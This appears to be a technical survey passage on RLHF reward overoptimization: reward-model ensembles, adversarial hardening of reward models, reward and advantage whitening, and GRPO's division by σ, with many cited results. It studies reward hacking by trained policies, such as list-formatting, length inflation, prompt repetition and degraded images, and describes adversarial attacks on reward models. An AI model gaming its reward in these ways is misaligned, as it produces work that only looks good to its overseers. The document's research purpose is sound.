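The usual way to estimate $s^2$ is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They optimized a Pythia-1.4B policy against the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels.

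With best-of-N, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but using the mean did not when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, which did not noticeably lower performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Under noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

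All five models started from the same pretrained network, so they could share its mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pretraining five T5 models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, which would make the lowest or median score across models meaningless, so the researchers added a small penalty to fix it. On summarization with the largest reward models, the best-of-64 answer beat the starting model's answer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

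Making the ensemble more diverse did not remove shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, even with the more diverse ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble scored the change higher, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ near the boundary between good and bad answers but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their data.

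Disagreement between reward models can also be uninformative on answers close to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that its correlation with gold reward was only −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting policy, but −0.70 on answers deliberately optimized to fool one reward model. A variance penalty therefore mostly adds noise early in training and becomes useful once the policy starts producing strange answers.

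Full ensembles take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that take less, including several scoring heads on one shared network, a small set of extra weights for each member, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several.

### Training reward models on adversarial answers

Bukharin and colleagues instead use disagreement between reward models to create training data. They train an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. They then add about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected answers, each paired with an ordinary answer as the preferred one, and train a new reward model. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer works.

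The attacks exposed odd weaknesses in leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded in 100% of sampled cases for the first model and 79% for the second.

In RLHF with human preference data, policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In experiments with a gold reward, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and milder decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse. The method also misses any error that both reward models share.

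Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use simpler attacks that misspell or swap words, replace tokens chosen by gradient, insert unrelated sentences, or perturb the model's internal representation of the text. Most of the training penalizes the reward model whenever a corrupted answer scores higher than the original. For a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the training cut the success rate of simple edits from 93% to 63%, but replacements proposed by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time when up to 512 edits were allowed.

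Even this partial robustness affected drift. Tamber and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale and trained Llama policies with β = 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained with the hardened reward models tended to have less KL per token than those trained with the ordinary one. At β = 0.02, a judge model preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the moderately hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The earlier Gaussian model predicts less drift and slightly better answers at a fixed KL coefficient if hardening removes error variance from the reward and the common scale leaves more room for real differences in quality.

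## Whitening rewards over a batch

Equally good reward models can differ in scale, so an engineer who replaces one with another would have to retune β. The usual remedy is whitening, which subtracts a mean from every reward and divides by a standard deviation σ. Training code differs in which rewards are used to compute the mean and σ, and in whether the KL penalty is applied before or after the division. That order can change how far the policy drifts.

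### Four versions

*Fixed normalization* computes the reward statistics once and keeps them constant throughout RL. In OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human preferences, the reference policy answers prompts from the training data, and the reward model scores the answers. Every later reward becomes $(r - \mu)/\sigma$, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) examines this code line by line.

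*Running normalization* updates μ and σ with each new batch of rewards during RL. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) uses it in the PPO-max recipe, which whitens each batch with the historical mean and variance, clips the result, and then subtracts the KL penalty.

*Batch reward whitening* rescales rewards using statistics from only the current batch or minibatch. OpenAI's code adds this step on top of fixed normalization and applies it after the KL penalty, when each token's reward is its share of the penalty and the last token's reward also includes the score. With 24-token answers, scores of variance 1 and negligible penalties, the standard deviation σ over all tokens is about 0.2, so whitening makes both scores and penalties about five times as large. The code then adds the mean $m$ back, which leaves a constant $m(1 - 1/\sigma)$ on every token.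 This constant is harmless in OpenAI's setup because all answers have 24 tokens. If lengths varied, it would act as a small bonus or penalty for each extra token.

*Batch advantage whitening* comes after the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the advantage in PPO already combines the reward model's score, the KL penalties and the value model's predictions, so whitening rescales all of them. GRPO keeps its KL penalty in a separate loss term, so whitening does not rescale it. Some toolkits whiten twice. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source framework, normalizes the rewards and then the advantages, using statistics pooled over all the machines in the run.

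### Whitening as a change of β

If the code whitens the rewards before subtracting the penalty, the exponent in the tilted optimum is $(r - \mu)/(\beta\sigma)$ instead of $r/\beta$. The constant μ has no effect, so whitening is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and multiplying β by σ. With σ = 5, a coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.25.

If the penalty comes first, the division shrinks reward and penalty alike, and the effective coefficient is still β. With the coefficient set to 1, the wide and narrow rewards from the four-answer example give:

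| | Wide reward | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|
| σ under the reference | 1.118 | 0.1118 |
| Effective β, whitening first | 1.118 | 0.1118 |
| Drift of the optimum, whitening first | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Effective β, penalty first | 1 | 1 |
| Drift of the optimum, penalty first | 0.44 nats | 0.006 nats |

The same β works across reward models only if rewards are whitened before the penalty is applied. Moving the whitening step after the penalty can change the optimal drift under the narrow reward by a factor of about 60, even if every setting stays the same.

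Normalization changes the effective KL coefficient from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}$, but *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $\alpha/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}$. The paper uses α for the KL coefficient and β for a function that shifts rewards. Its expression is the coefficient to use with the normalized rewards to get the same policy as before. For a given reward, the rescaling also changes the optimal policy, although the paper states that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Answers with higher rewards still gain more relative to the others.

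Because σ is positive, whitening preserves the ranking of answers to a prompt and the ratios between their score margins. An answer that the proxy overrates therefore stays overrated by the same fraction of the spread in scores. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing all advantages in a batch by one σ leaves the optimal update unchanged, whereas using a different factor for each prompt can change it. This result applies to an objective in which every term scales with the advantages. A KL loss outside the whitened advantages is not divided by σ, so σ then affects the weight of the reward relative to the KL loss.

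### Differences between prompts

Portability also has a limit that the single-prompt example hides. The σ of a batch includes the differences in average score between prompts, and these do not move the policy. If a fraction $w$ of the total variance comes from answers to the same prompt, then for a strong penalty applied after whitening, the average drift of the optimum is about

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{w}{2\beta^2}.$$

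Razin and colleagues divided all rewards by such a σ in their experiment with six reward models, and $w$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 across the models. If the rewards on each prompt were Gaussian, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would drift 0.22 nats with the lowest-$w$ model and 1.26 nats with the highest.

Differences between prompts also add noise. For example, a batch might contain a hard prompt whose answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an easy prompt whose answers score 10, 11, 12 and 13. The batch mean is 6.5 and σ is 5.1, so the best answer to the hard prompt gets an advantage of −0.68, while the worst answer to the easy prompt gets +0.68. The offset shared by a prompt's answers doesn't change the expected gradient, but with few samples per prompt it can obscure the comparison between answers.

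This may be what happened in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), which trained a model to rewrite queries and documents for search. With batch whitening, query difficulty dominated the advantages and training achieved almost nothing. Subtracting each group's mean and multiplying by a fixed scale worked best.

A hybrid avoids both problems by subtracting each prompt's mean and then dividing by one σ for the whole batch. That σ now measures only the spread among answers to the same prompt. The hybrid also preserves real differences in spread between prompts. A group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 still gets advantages ten times as large as a group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a separate σ for each prompt can erase this distinction.

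### When σ shrinks during training

Fixed normalization keeps the effective penalty coefficient at βσ throughout a run, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the code recomputes σ from the policy's current answers, the coefficient changes with the policy. As the answers converge, σ falls, so a penalty applied after whitening weakens relative to the raw reward when the policy has already moved.

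Suppose every prompt in a batch has the wide reward. Once the policy gives D 97% of the time and each other answer 1% of the time, σ has fallen from 1.118 to 0.37, and the effective coefficient has fallen to a third of its original value. The lower coefficient favors an even more concentrated policy, which lowers σ again.

Whether this process stops depends on β. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation under the policy that is optimal for an effective coefficient $b$. Training can settle only where

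$$b = \beta\,\sigma_b, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\sigma_b}{b} = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

For the wide reward, $\sigma_b/b$ never exceeds 0.86, so there is no stable solution when β is below about 1.16. At β = 2 there is one, and the policy drifts 0.14 nats, compared with 0.12 under a fixed σ. At β = 1, the policy stops at 0.37 nats with a fixed σ, but goes all the way to D, at 1.39 nats, when σ is recomputed from every batch.

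Real runs are less extreme, partly because other prompts in the batch usually keep σ up. Also, once every sampled answer is D, the reward differences vanish, so the penalty pulls the policy back a little. With Gaussian rewards there is no feedback, because tilting doesn't change their spread. The penalty also doesn't weaken if the code subtracts it before whitening.

Whitening also magnifies noise as σ falls. Suppose real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1 at the start and 0.1 later, while the reward model's random error stays at 0.2. After whitening, the error's standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.89, and its share of the variance rises from 4% to 80%. The share would also rise without whitening, but the rewards would shrink, whereas whitening keeps their standard deviation at 1.

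A running record can do the opposite if its memory is long. If rewards average 0 with σ = 1 in the first half of a run and 3 with σ = 0.5 in the second, σ over the whole run is 1.7, because it includes the rise in the average. The penalty ends up tighter than it began, even though the current rewards vary less.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of a shrinking σ in *Part I*, a comparison of common RL techniques for reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with 128 prompts per batch and eight answers to each. On easy problems, σ dropped quickly as the answers converged. Dividing by σ then inflated the updates and destabilized training, and removing the division improved test accuracy. On hard problems, σ stayed fairly high and the division made little difference.

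### Early practice with PPO

OpenAI's 2019 code doesn't show which of its steps helped. Hugging Face closely reproduced its learning curves on two tasks, training GPT-2 to write in a positive or a descriptive style, but kept all the whitening steps, so this doesn't show it either. Whitening alone did not make the size of updates predictable. PyTorch's version of Adam treats the constant ε differently from the original TensorFlow version, and this difference alone made the policy's early movement, measured in KL, about six times as large.

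Zheng and colleagues compared variants of PPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tracked KL divergence from the starting model, answer length and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own text). In the plain PPO run, reward kept rising, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. KL and length rose, perplexity fell, and the distribution of rewards developed a long tail. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse".

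They first tried reward scaling, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum. Engstrom and colleagues had found in 2020 that this mattered for PPO on classic control tasks. For the language model, the curves looked much the same with and without it. That is plausible for a run with no KL penalty, where an optimizer such as Adam cancels most of the effect of multiplying rewards by a constant.

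Whitening and then clipping the rewards made training more stable than plain PPO, and doing the same to the advantages had a similar effect. The curves for different clipping limits looked alike early in training. Later, looser limits led to higher reward and more policy drift, but not to better answers according to human raters. Even a setting that looked stable, with whitened rewards clipped at ±0.3, showed the same upward trends in KL and length, so Zheng and colleagues expected it to collapse too if training continued. Combining the treatments could make training worse, because changes to the advantages and to the value model's loss conflicted. Zheng and colleagues recommend whitening and clipping only the rewards.

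Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the curves changed markedly late in training, and answer quality improved while KL stayed close to zero. Across several coefficients, smaller values consistently gave higher reward and more drift. PPO-max, which combines running whitening, clipping and a KL penalty with several other changes, stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

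These experiments support the KL penalty much more strongly than the whitening. The whitened runs also used clipping, which limits extreme rewards in a way that division by σ does not, so clipping may explain the gain in stability. PPO-max applies the KL penalty after whitening, so the penalty's coefficient is in units of σ and must be multiplied by σ before it is used with raw rewards.

### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

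*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for whitening advantages over the whole batch instead of over each prompt's group. In a small group, an unusual reward noticeably changes the σ it is divided by. In a batch of 1,024, the effect is usually negligible, but extreme scores remain a problem. One answer 100 standard deviations above the rest raises σ to about 3.3 times its normal value, which shrinks the other advantages to less than a third of their normal size.

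The method has two versions, which place the KL penalty differently. The basic version samples one answer per prompt and subtracts the penalty from the reward before whitening, so β is still measured in raw reward units. The version with a baseline uses the hybrid of group mean and batch σ and puts the penalty in a separate loss, so the penalty's effective coefficient is βσ. This difference might explain why the basic version works best, as Hu and colleagues report, when right and wrong answers score 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Without a penalty, whitening would make the two scoring schemes equivalent. With the penalty subtracted first, doubling the gap between right and wrong halves the penalty's relative strength.

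Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model built from about 700,000 preference pairs. GRPO's reward rose faster, but so did its KL, while the basic version of REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily with much less drift. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO scored 46.8. Hu and colleagues take GRPO's higher KL as a sign of reward hacking. The extra drift at least seems wasted, given the similar scores, but whitening may not explain it, since the two methods also differ in the number of answers per prompt, the KL estimator and where the penalty is applied.

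For mathematics with Python tools, the version with a baseline averaged 24.1% over five competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. Liu and colleagues tested the divisor more cleanly, because they kept the group mean and changed only σ. Dividing by the batch's σ gave better accuracy than dividing by each group's σ, with both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter base models.

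*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared whitening over a minibatch, over each group, and not at all. It found no significant difference in test results or in how answer length grew. Mistral chose the minibatch version to avoid giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

Pooling fails more clearly when a batch mixes rewards from different sources. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained several language models together on a search task, each with its own role. Whitening all their rewards with one shared mean and σ worked poorly. Giving each model its own σ helped more than giving each its own mean, and doing both worked best. The separate σ probably helped more because the models' advantages differed more in spread than in average level.

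## Dividing by the standard deviation for each prompt

GRPO also whitens rewards, but it takes the mean and σ from the answers to a single prompt. Unless those answers all score the same, their advantages have a variance of 1, whether the raw scores differ by ten points or by a thousandth of a point. This changes which prompts move the policy most and how strongly a KL penalty constrains the policy on each prompt.

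### The update for a right-or-wrong reward

Suppose the policy samples $G$ answers to a prompt and a checker marks $k$ of them correct, where $k$ is neither 0 nor $G$. The mean reward is $k/G$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each wrong answer $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the correct answers, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. Moving the weights along $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones. The correct answers make up a share $k/G$ of the group, so their combined weight in the update is $(k/G)(1-k/G)$ divided by σ. That product equals $\sigma^2$, which leaves a weight of σ. The wrong answers have the same combined weight with a minus sign. On the first gradient step of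 a batch, before ratio clipping has any effect and leaving out the KL term, the group's update is therefore

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Without the division, each side's combined weight is $\sigma^2$ instead of σ, and the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") makes this change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the identity for any policy and any group size. For groups of eight it gives:

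| Correct answers | Advantages with division (correct, wrong) | Multiplier with division, σ | Multiplier without, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 4 of 8 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The evenly split group's multiplier is 2.3 times the other group's without dividing by the standard deviation, and 1.5 times with it.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the exact size of the update, which is true only if $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has length 1, as it does for the one-parameter prompts in their simulation. In a large network, much of that difference is sampling noise, especially when $\bar s_+$ comes from a single answer. The squared advantages always add up to $G$, so if the answers' gradients have independent noise of similar size, the noise in a GRPO update has the same typical length for every $k$, and only the useful part of the update scales with σ.

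### More weight for very easy and very hard prompts

In a very large group, $k/G$ is simply the success rate $p$. The undivided update is then $\nabla p$, so Dr. GRPO climbs the average success rate. GRPO's update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big),$$

so GRPO climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves everything, but they value progress along the way differently. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the arcsine objective, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020. Dr. GRPO's developers called this a difficulty bias. Whether it is a fault depends on the goal. Extra pressure on hard problems is often welcome, but the same formula puts equal extra pressure on problems that the policy already solves 95% of the time.

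Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts extra weight, but it doesn't make their updates larger than those of medium prompts. With large groups, the multiplier for a prompt solved 5% of the time is 44% of the multiplier for one solved half the time, compared with 19% without the division.

To see how much this matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. They calculated how much of the total multiplier would go to each level of difficulty in the large-group limit:

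| Problems | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Solved 40% to 60% of the time | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The effect is considerably weaker in small groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share for the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. In an exact calculation for single prompts, the division boosts a prompt solved 5% of the time, relative to one solved half the time, by a factor of 2.3 in very large groups but only 1.3 in groups of eight. This is mainly because most groups of eight contain no correct answer to the harder prompt.

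### Silent groups and DAPO's filter

When every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, σ is zero and so is every advantage. Bay and Yearick call such a group *silent*. It occurs with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight is silent, meaning that its attempts all succeed or all fail, 0.8% of the time for a prompt solved half the time and 66% of the time for a prompt solved 5% of the time. On Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be silent, and 17% of groups of 64. About 11% of the problems had either no successes or no failures in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as silent at any group size, although a problem with no successes in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 1%.

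Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help with a silent group, because its rewards are all the same and there is no difference to magnify. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 method, discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. This makes each batch's update larger and less noisy. But if the replacement prompts come from the same pool, the average direction of the reward update stays the same, since the silent groups contributed nothing to it. The filter alone therefore doesn't remove the extra weight GRPO gives to extreme prompts.

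Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO's filter was faster than both but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Since 1/σ is at least 2 for a 0/1 reward, dividing by σ at least doubles every update, so part of GRPO's lead may come simply from larger updates. Adam would cancel much of the increase that is common to all prompts.

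### The effective KL coefficient

The division by σ doesn't touch GRPO's KL penalty, which sits outside the advantage in the objective set out by Liu and colleagues. If $V$ is the expected reward on a prompt, the expected gradient in the large-group limit is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\nabla V - \beta\,\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\nabla V - \beta\sigma\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}\big).$$

The expression inside the brackets is the usual penalized objective with a coefficient of βσ, and it determines where the policy converges. The factor outside the brackets changes only how fast the policy gets there. Since σ is different for each prompt, the penalty is weaker on prompts whose rewards vary less, and the policy can drift further on them.

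Putting βσ into the earlier approximation for drift gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\beta\sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{2\beta^2},$$

which no longer depends on the reward variance. The two Gaussian prompts from earlier, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, show what this does. The table compares three divisors at β = 0.5, with equal numbers of both prompts. The batch σ measures the spread around each prompt's own mean and comes to 1.46.

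| Divisor | Drift, narrow prompt | Drift, wide prompt | Average drift | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 nats | 8 nats | 4.25 nats | 4.25 |
| Each prompt's own σ | 2 nats | 2 nats | 2 nats | 2.5 |
| One σ for the batch | 0.24 nats | 3.8 nats | 2 nats | 2.9 |

At the same average drift, dividing by each prompt's own σ gains about a seventh less reward than dividing by the batch σ, because it produces as much drift on prompts with small reward differences as on prompts with large ones. That comparison assumes a point of reward represents the same gain in quality on both prompts. If the reward model instead stretches its scores fourfold on the wide prompt, and real quality varies equally on both, dividing by each prompt's own σ gains an average of 1.0 in units of real quality, compared with 0.86 for the batch σ. The better divisor therefore depends on whether differences in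 spread between prompts reflect real differences in quality or are artifacts of the reward model.

The policy also changes σ as it moves. The feedback loop described earlier, in which a shrinking σ loosens the penalty, is stronger here because other prompts in the batch no longer keep σ from shrinking.

With 0/1 rewards and small groups, silent groups limit how weak the KL penalty can get relative to the reward, because they apply the penalty with no gradient from the reward. Averaged over all groups of eight, the effective coefficient is 0.54β for a prompt solved half the time, 0.40β for one solved 5% of the time, and never less than β/√7, or 0.38β. The penalty is therefore at most about 30% weaker for low-variance prompts than for prompts solved half the time. A learned reward has no such minimum. If eight answers all receive slightly different scores within a hundredth of a point, the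 effective coefficient is less than a hundredth of β.

### The step-size argument for division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of giving each prompt a suitable step size. A gradient is accurate only near the point where the algorithm computes it, and the more sharply the objective curves, the shorter the step that is safe. For 0/1 rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most

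$$4X^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $X$ measures the size of the inputs to their simplified policy. Low reward variance therefore guarantees low curvature, and such a prompt can safely take a longer step.

This doesn't justify dividing by the variance instead of its square root, because a long step can carry the policy to a region where the variance, and with it the possible curvature, is higher. Ge and colleagues show that within a distance of $\sigma/X$, the curvature stays below $2.5X^2\sigma$. A step size proportional to $1/\sigma$, which GRPO uses, is safe within that region.

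They then bound how quickly the gradient must shrink during training. The bound for GRPO is the bound for updates without the division, multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and steps. GRPO's guarantee is therefore better when that average is below 0.4 and worse when it is above, as it is if the policy solves every problem half the time. A better guarantee doesn't prove faster training, because both are upper bounds and real runs may do much better than either.

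The proof makes strong assumptions: each question has exactly one correct answer, the logits are linear in the weights, there is no KL penalty, the algorithm uses exact gradients and variances, and training on one prompt doesn't affect any other. Ge and colleagues ran some checks on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but overlapped more as training went on. A proxy for curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance within the same training step, but no correlation across steps.

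Their experiments kept the group mean as the baseline and changed only the divisor. After 500 steps with groups of eight, accuracy averaged over three runs was:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group σ | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch σ | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without division, so tuning doesn't explain their ranking. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. On the hard problems, GRPO's lead over undivided training then grew to about 7 points by step 300 and narrowed to about 3 by the end. This suggests that division mostly made learning faster, at least on problems the policy could eventually solve without it.

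Results on a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. In a single run on harder MATH problems, dividing by the group σ gave a final score on AMC, a set of competition problems, about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch σ and 6 points higher than not dividing. On an easier training set, where the model solved 68% of the problems before RL, accuracy on the training problems late in training was 85.9% with the group σ, 85.4% with the batch σ and 86.1% with no division, over three runs. These results are a tie, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points.

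Ge and colleagues point out that with eight 0/1 rewards, σ in a mixed group always lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by σ can therefore change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5. That limit also applied to the smaller model, for which division helped, so they attribute the tie to the shortage of unsolved problems. Choosing which prompts to train on helped slightly more. A variant that samples prompts in proportion to a running estimate of σ reached 87.1%, mainly because it no longer wasted samples on solved problems.

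### Magnified noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give an argument against division for prompts with little reward variance. Let an answer's reward be its expected reward plus random noise with variance $\nu^2$. With $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, the mean squared error of the group's gradient estimate after division is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2.$$

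Dividing by the standard deviation introduces the factor $1/\mathrm{Var}(r)$. As a result, if the reward variance falls to a tenth while the noise stays the same, the minimum error becomes ten times as large.

This growth has a limit, because $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ includes the noise. The ratio $\nu^2/\mathrm{Var}(r)$ can't exceed 1, which it reaches when the answers differ only by noise. Division then makes that group's advantages as large as any other group's, even though they are meaningless. Division scales the useful part of a prompt's gradient by the same factor as the noise, so it does harm by giving noisy prompts a larger share of the batch gradient, not by lowering any single prompt's signal-to-noise ratio. For a checker that always gives the same answer the same score, $\nu$ is zero and the bound is uninformative, so the argument applies best to random environments and noisy judges.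 The small, arbitrary score differences of a learned reward model cause a similar problem, but they repeat every time the model scores the same text, so the policy can also learn to exploit them.

Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents on games, mathematics and other tasks, using rewards from the environment rather than a learned reward model. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, the update came mostly from the KL penalty and entropy bonus.

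This is consistent with the result that GRPO holds the policy less tightly to the reference model on low-variance prompts, because variance can be low for different reasons. If the scores are merely on a narrow scale, dividing by σ completely restores the reward gradient. If nearly all the answers fail, as on a hard problem with a 0/1 reward, the reward gradient still shrinks in proportion to σ after division. Division makes it larger relative to the KL gradient, but it can still be the smaller of the two.

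Wang and colleagues blame weak reward gradients for "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but depends less and less on the prompt. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause than the KL penalty, since they also prove that a policy close enough to the reference must depend on the prompt nearly as much as the reference does.

Their remedy is to rank the prompts in a batch by reward variance, keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total, and skip the rest. This removes more prompts than DAPO, which drops only those with no variance. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GRPO, the filter raised the average peak success rate over four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%, though it lowered the rate on one of them by 3 points. The benefit disappeared in a navigation game when Wang and colleagues made 80% or more of the moves random,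 because most of the variance then came from luck.

The same experiments contain a result in favor of division. Without the filter, the peak success rates were:

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake (navigation) | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.8% |

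The whole difference in the average comes from FrozenLake. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so early successes may be rare enough for the extra weight to matter. Dr. GRPO usually also drops GRPO's division by answer length, so the gap may not be entirely due to σ.

### Bias in small groups

Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the estimate is biased in the groups that produce an update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyze this mainly for 0/1 rewards. A hard prompt produces a mixed group, with both correct and wrong answers, only when the policy happens to get at least one answer right. If the true success rate is 5%, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight is about 15%. This baseline is too high, so correct answers receive too little credit. On easy prompts the error is reversed,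 and wrong answers receive too small a penalty.

Without division, this error is less serious than the title suggests. Yang and colleagues state that it averages to zero once silent groups are included, and those groups are part of training. On average, the undivided update points along the true gradient, but its length is $(G-1)/G$ of what it should be for every prompt. A slightly higher learning rate corrects that.

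Errors in the estimated standard deviation don't average out when we divide by it, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. At a success rate of 5%, a correct answer would have an advantage of 4.36 if we used the exact mean and standard deviation. When both are estimated from a group of eight, its advantage is at most 2.65 and averages 2.35. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by σ leaves a bias of this kind, and they show that selecting groups by their spread can also bias the baseline for bounded continuous rewards. Small groups therefore give hard prompts only part of the extra weight that large-group theory predicts.

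The correction gives more weight to prompts that look hard based on the model's recent success rates and less to easy ones. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may come simply from the extra weight on hard prompts, which could help even if the original estimates were unbiased.

### Reward hacking in image models

The clearest evidence that dividing by σ can encourage reward hacking comes from image generation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) observes that image reward models often give nearly the same score to similar images in one group. σ is then tiny, so the division turns small, often meaningless differences in score into full-sized advantages.

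He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO to draw legible text, using a text-recognition score as the reward. To detect hacking, they scored the images with several reward models that played no part in the training. After 600 steps:

| | Text score (trained) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
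| Division, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No division, no KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
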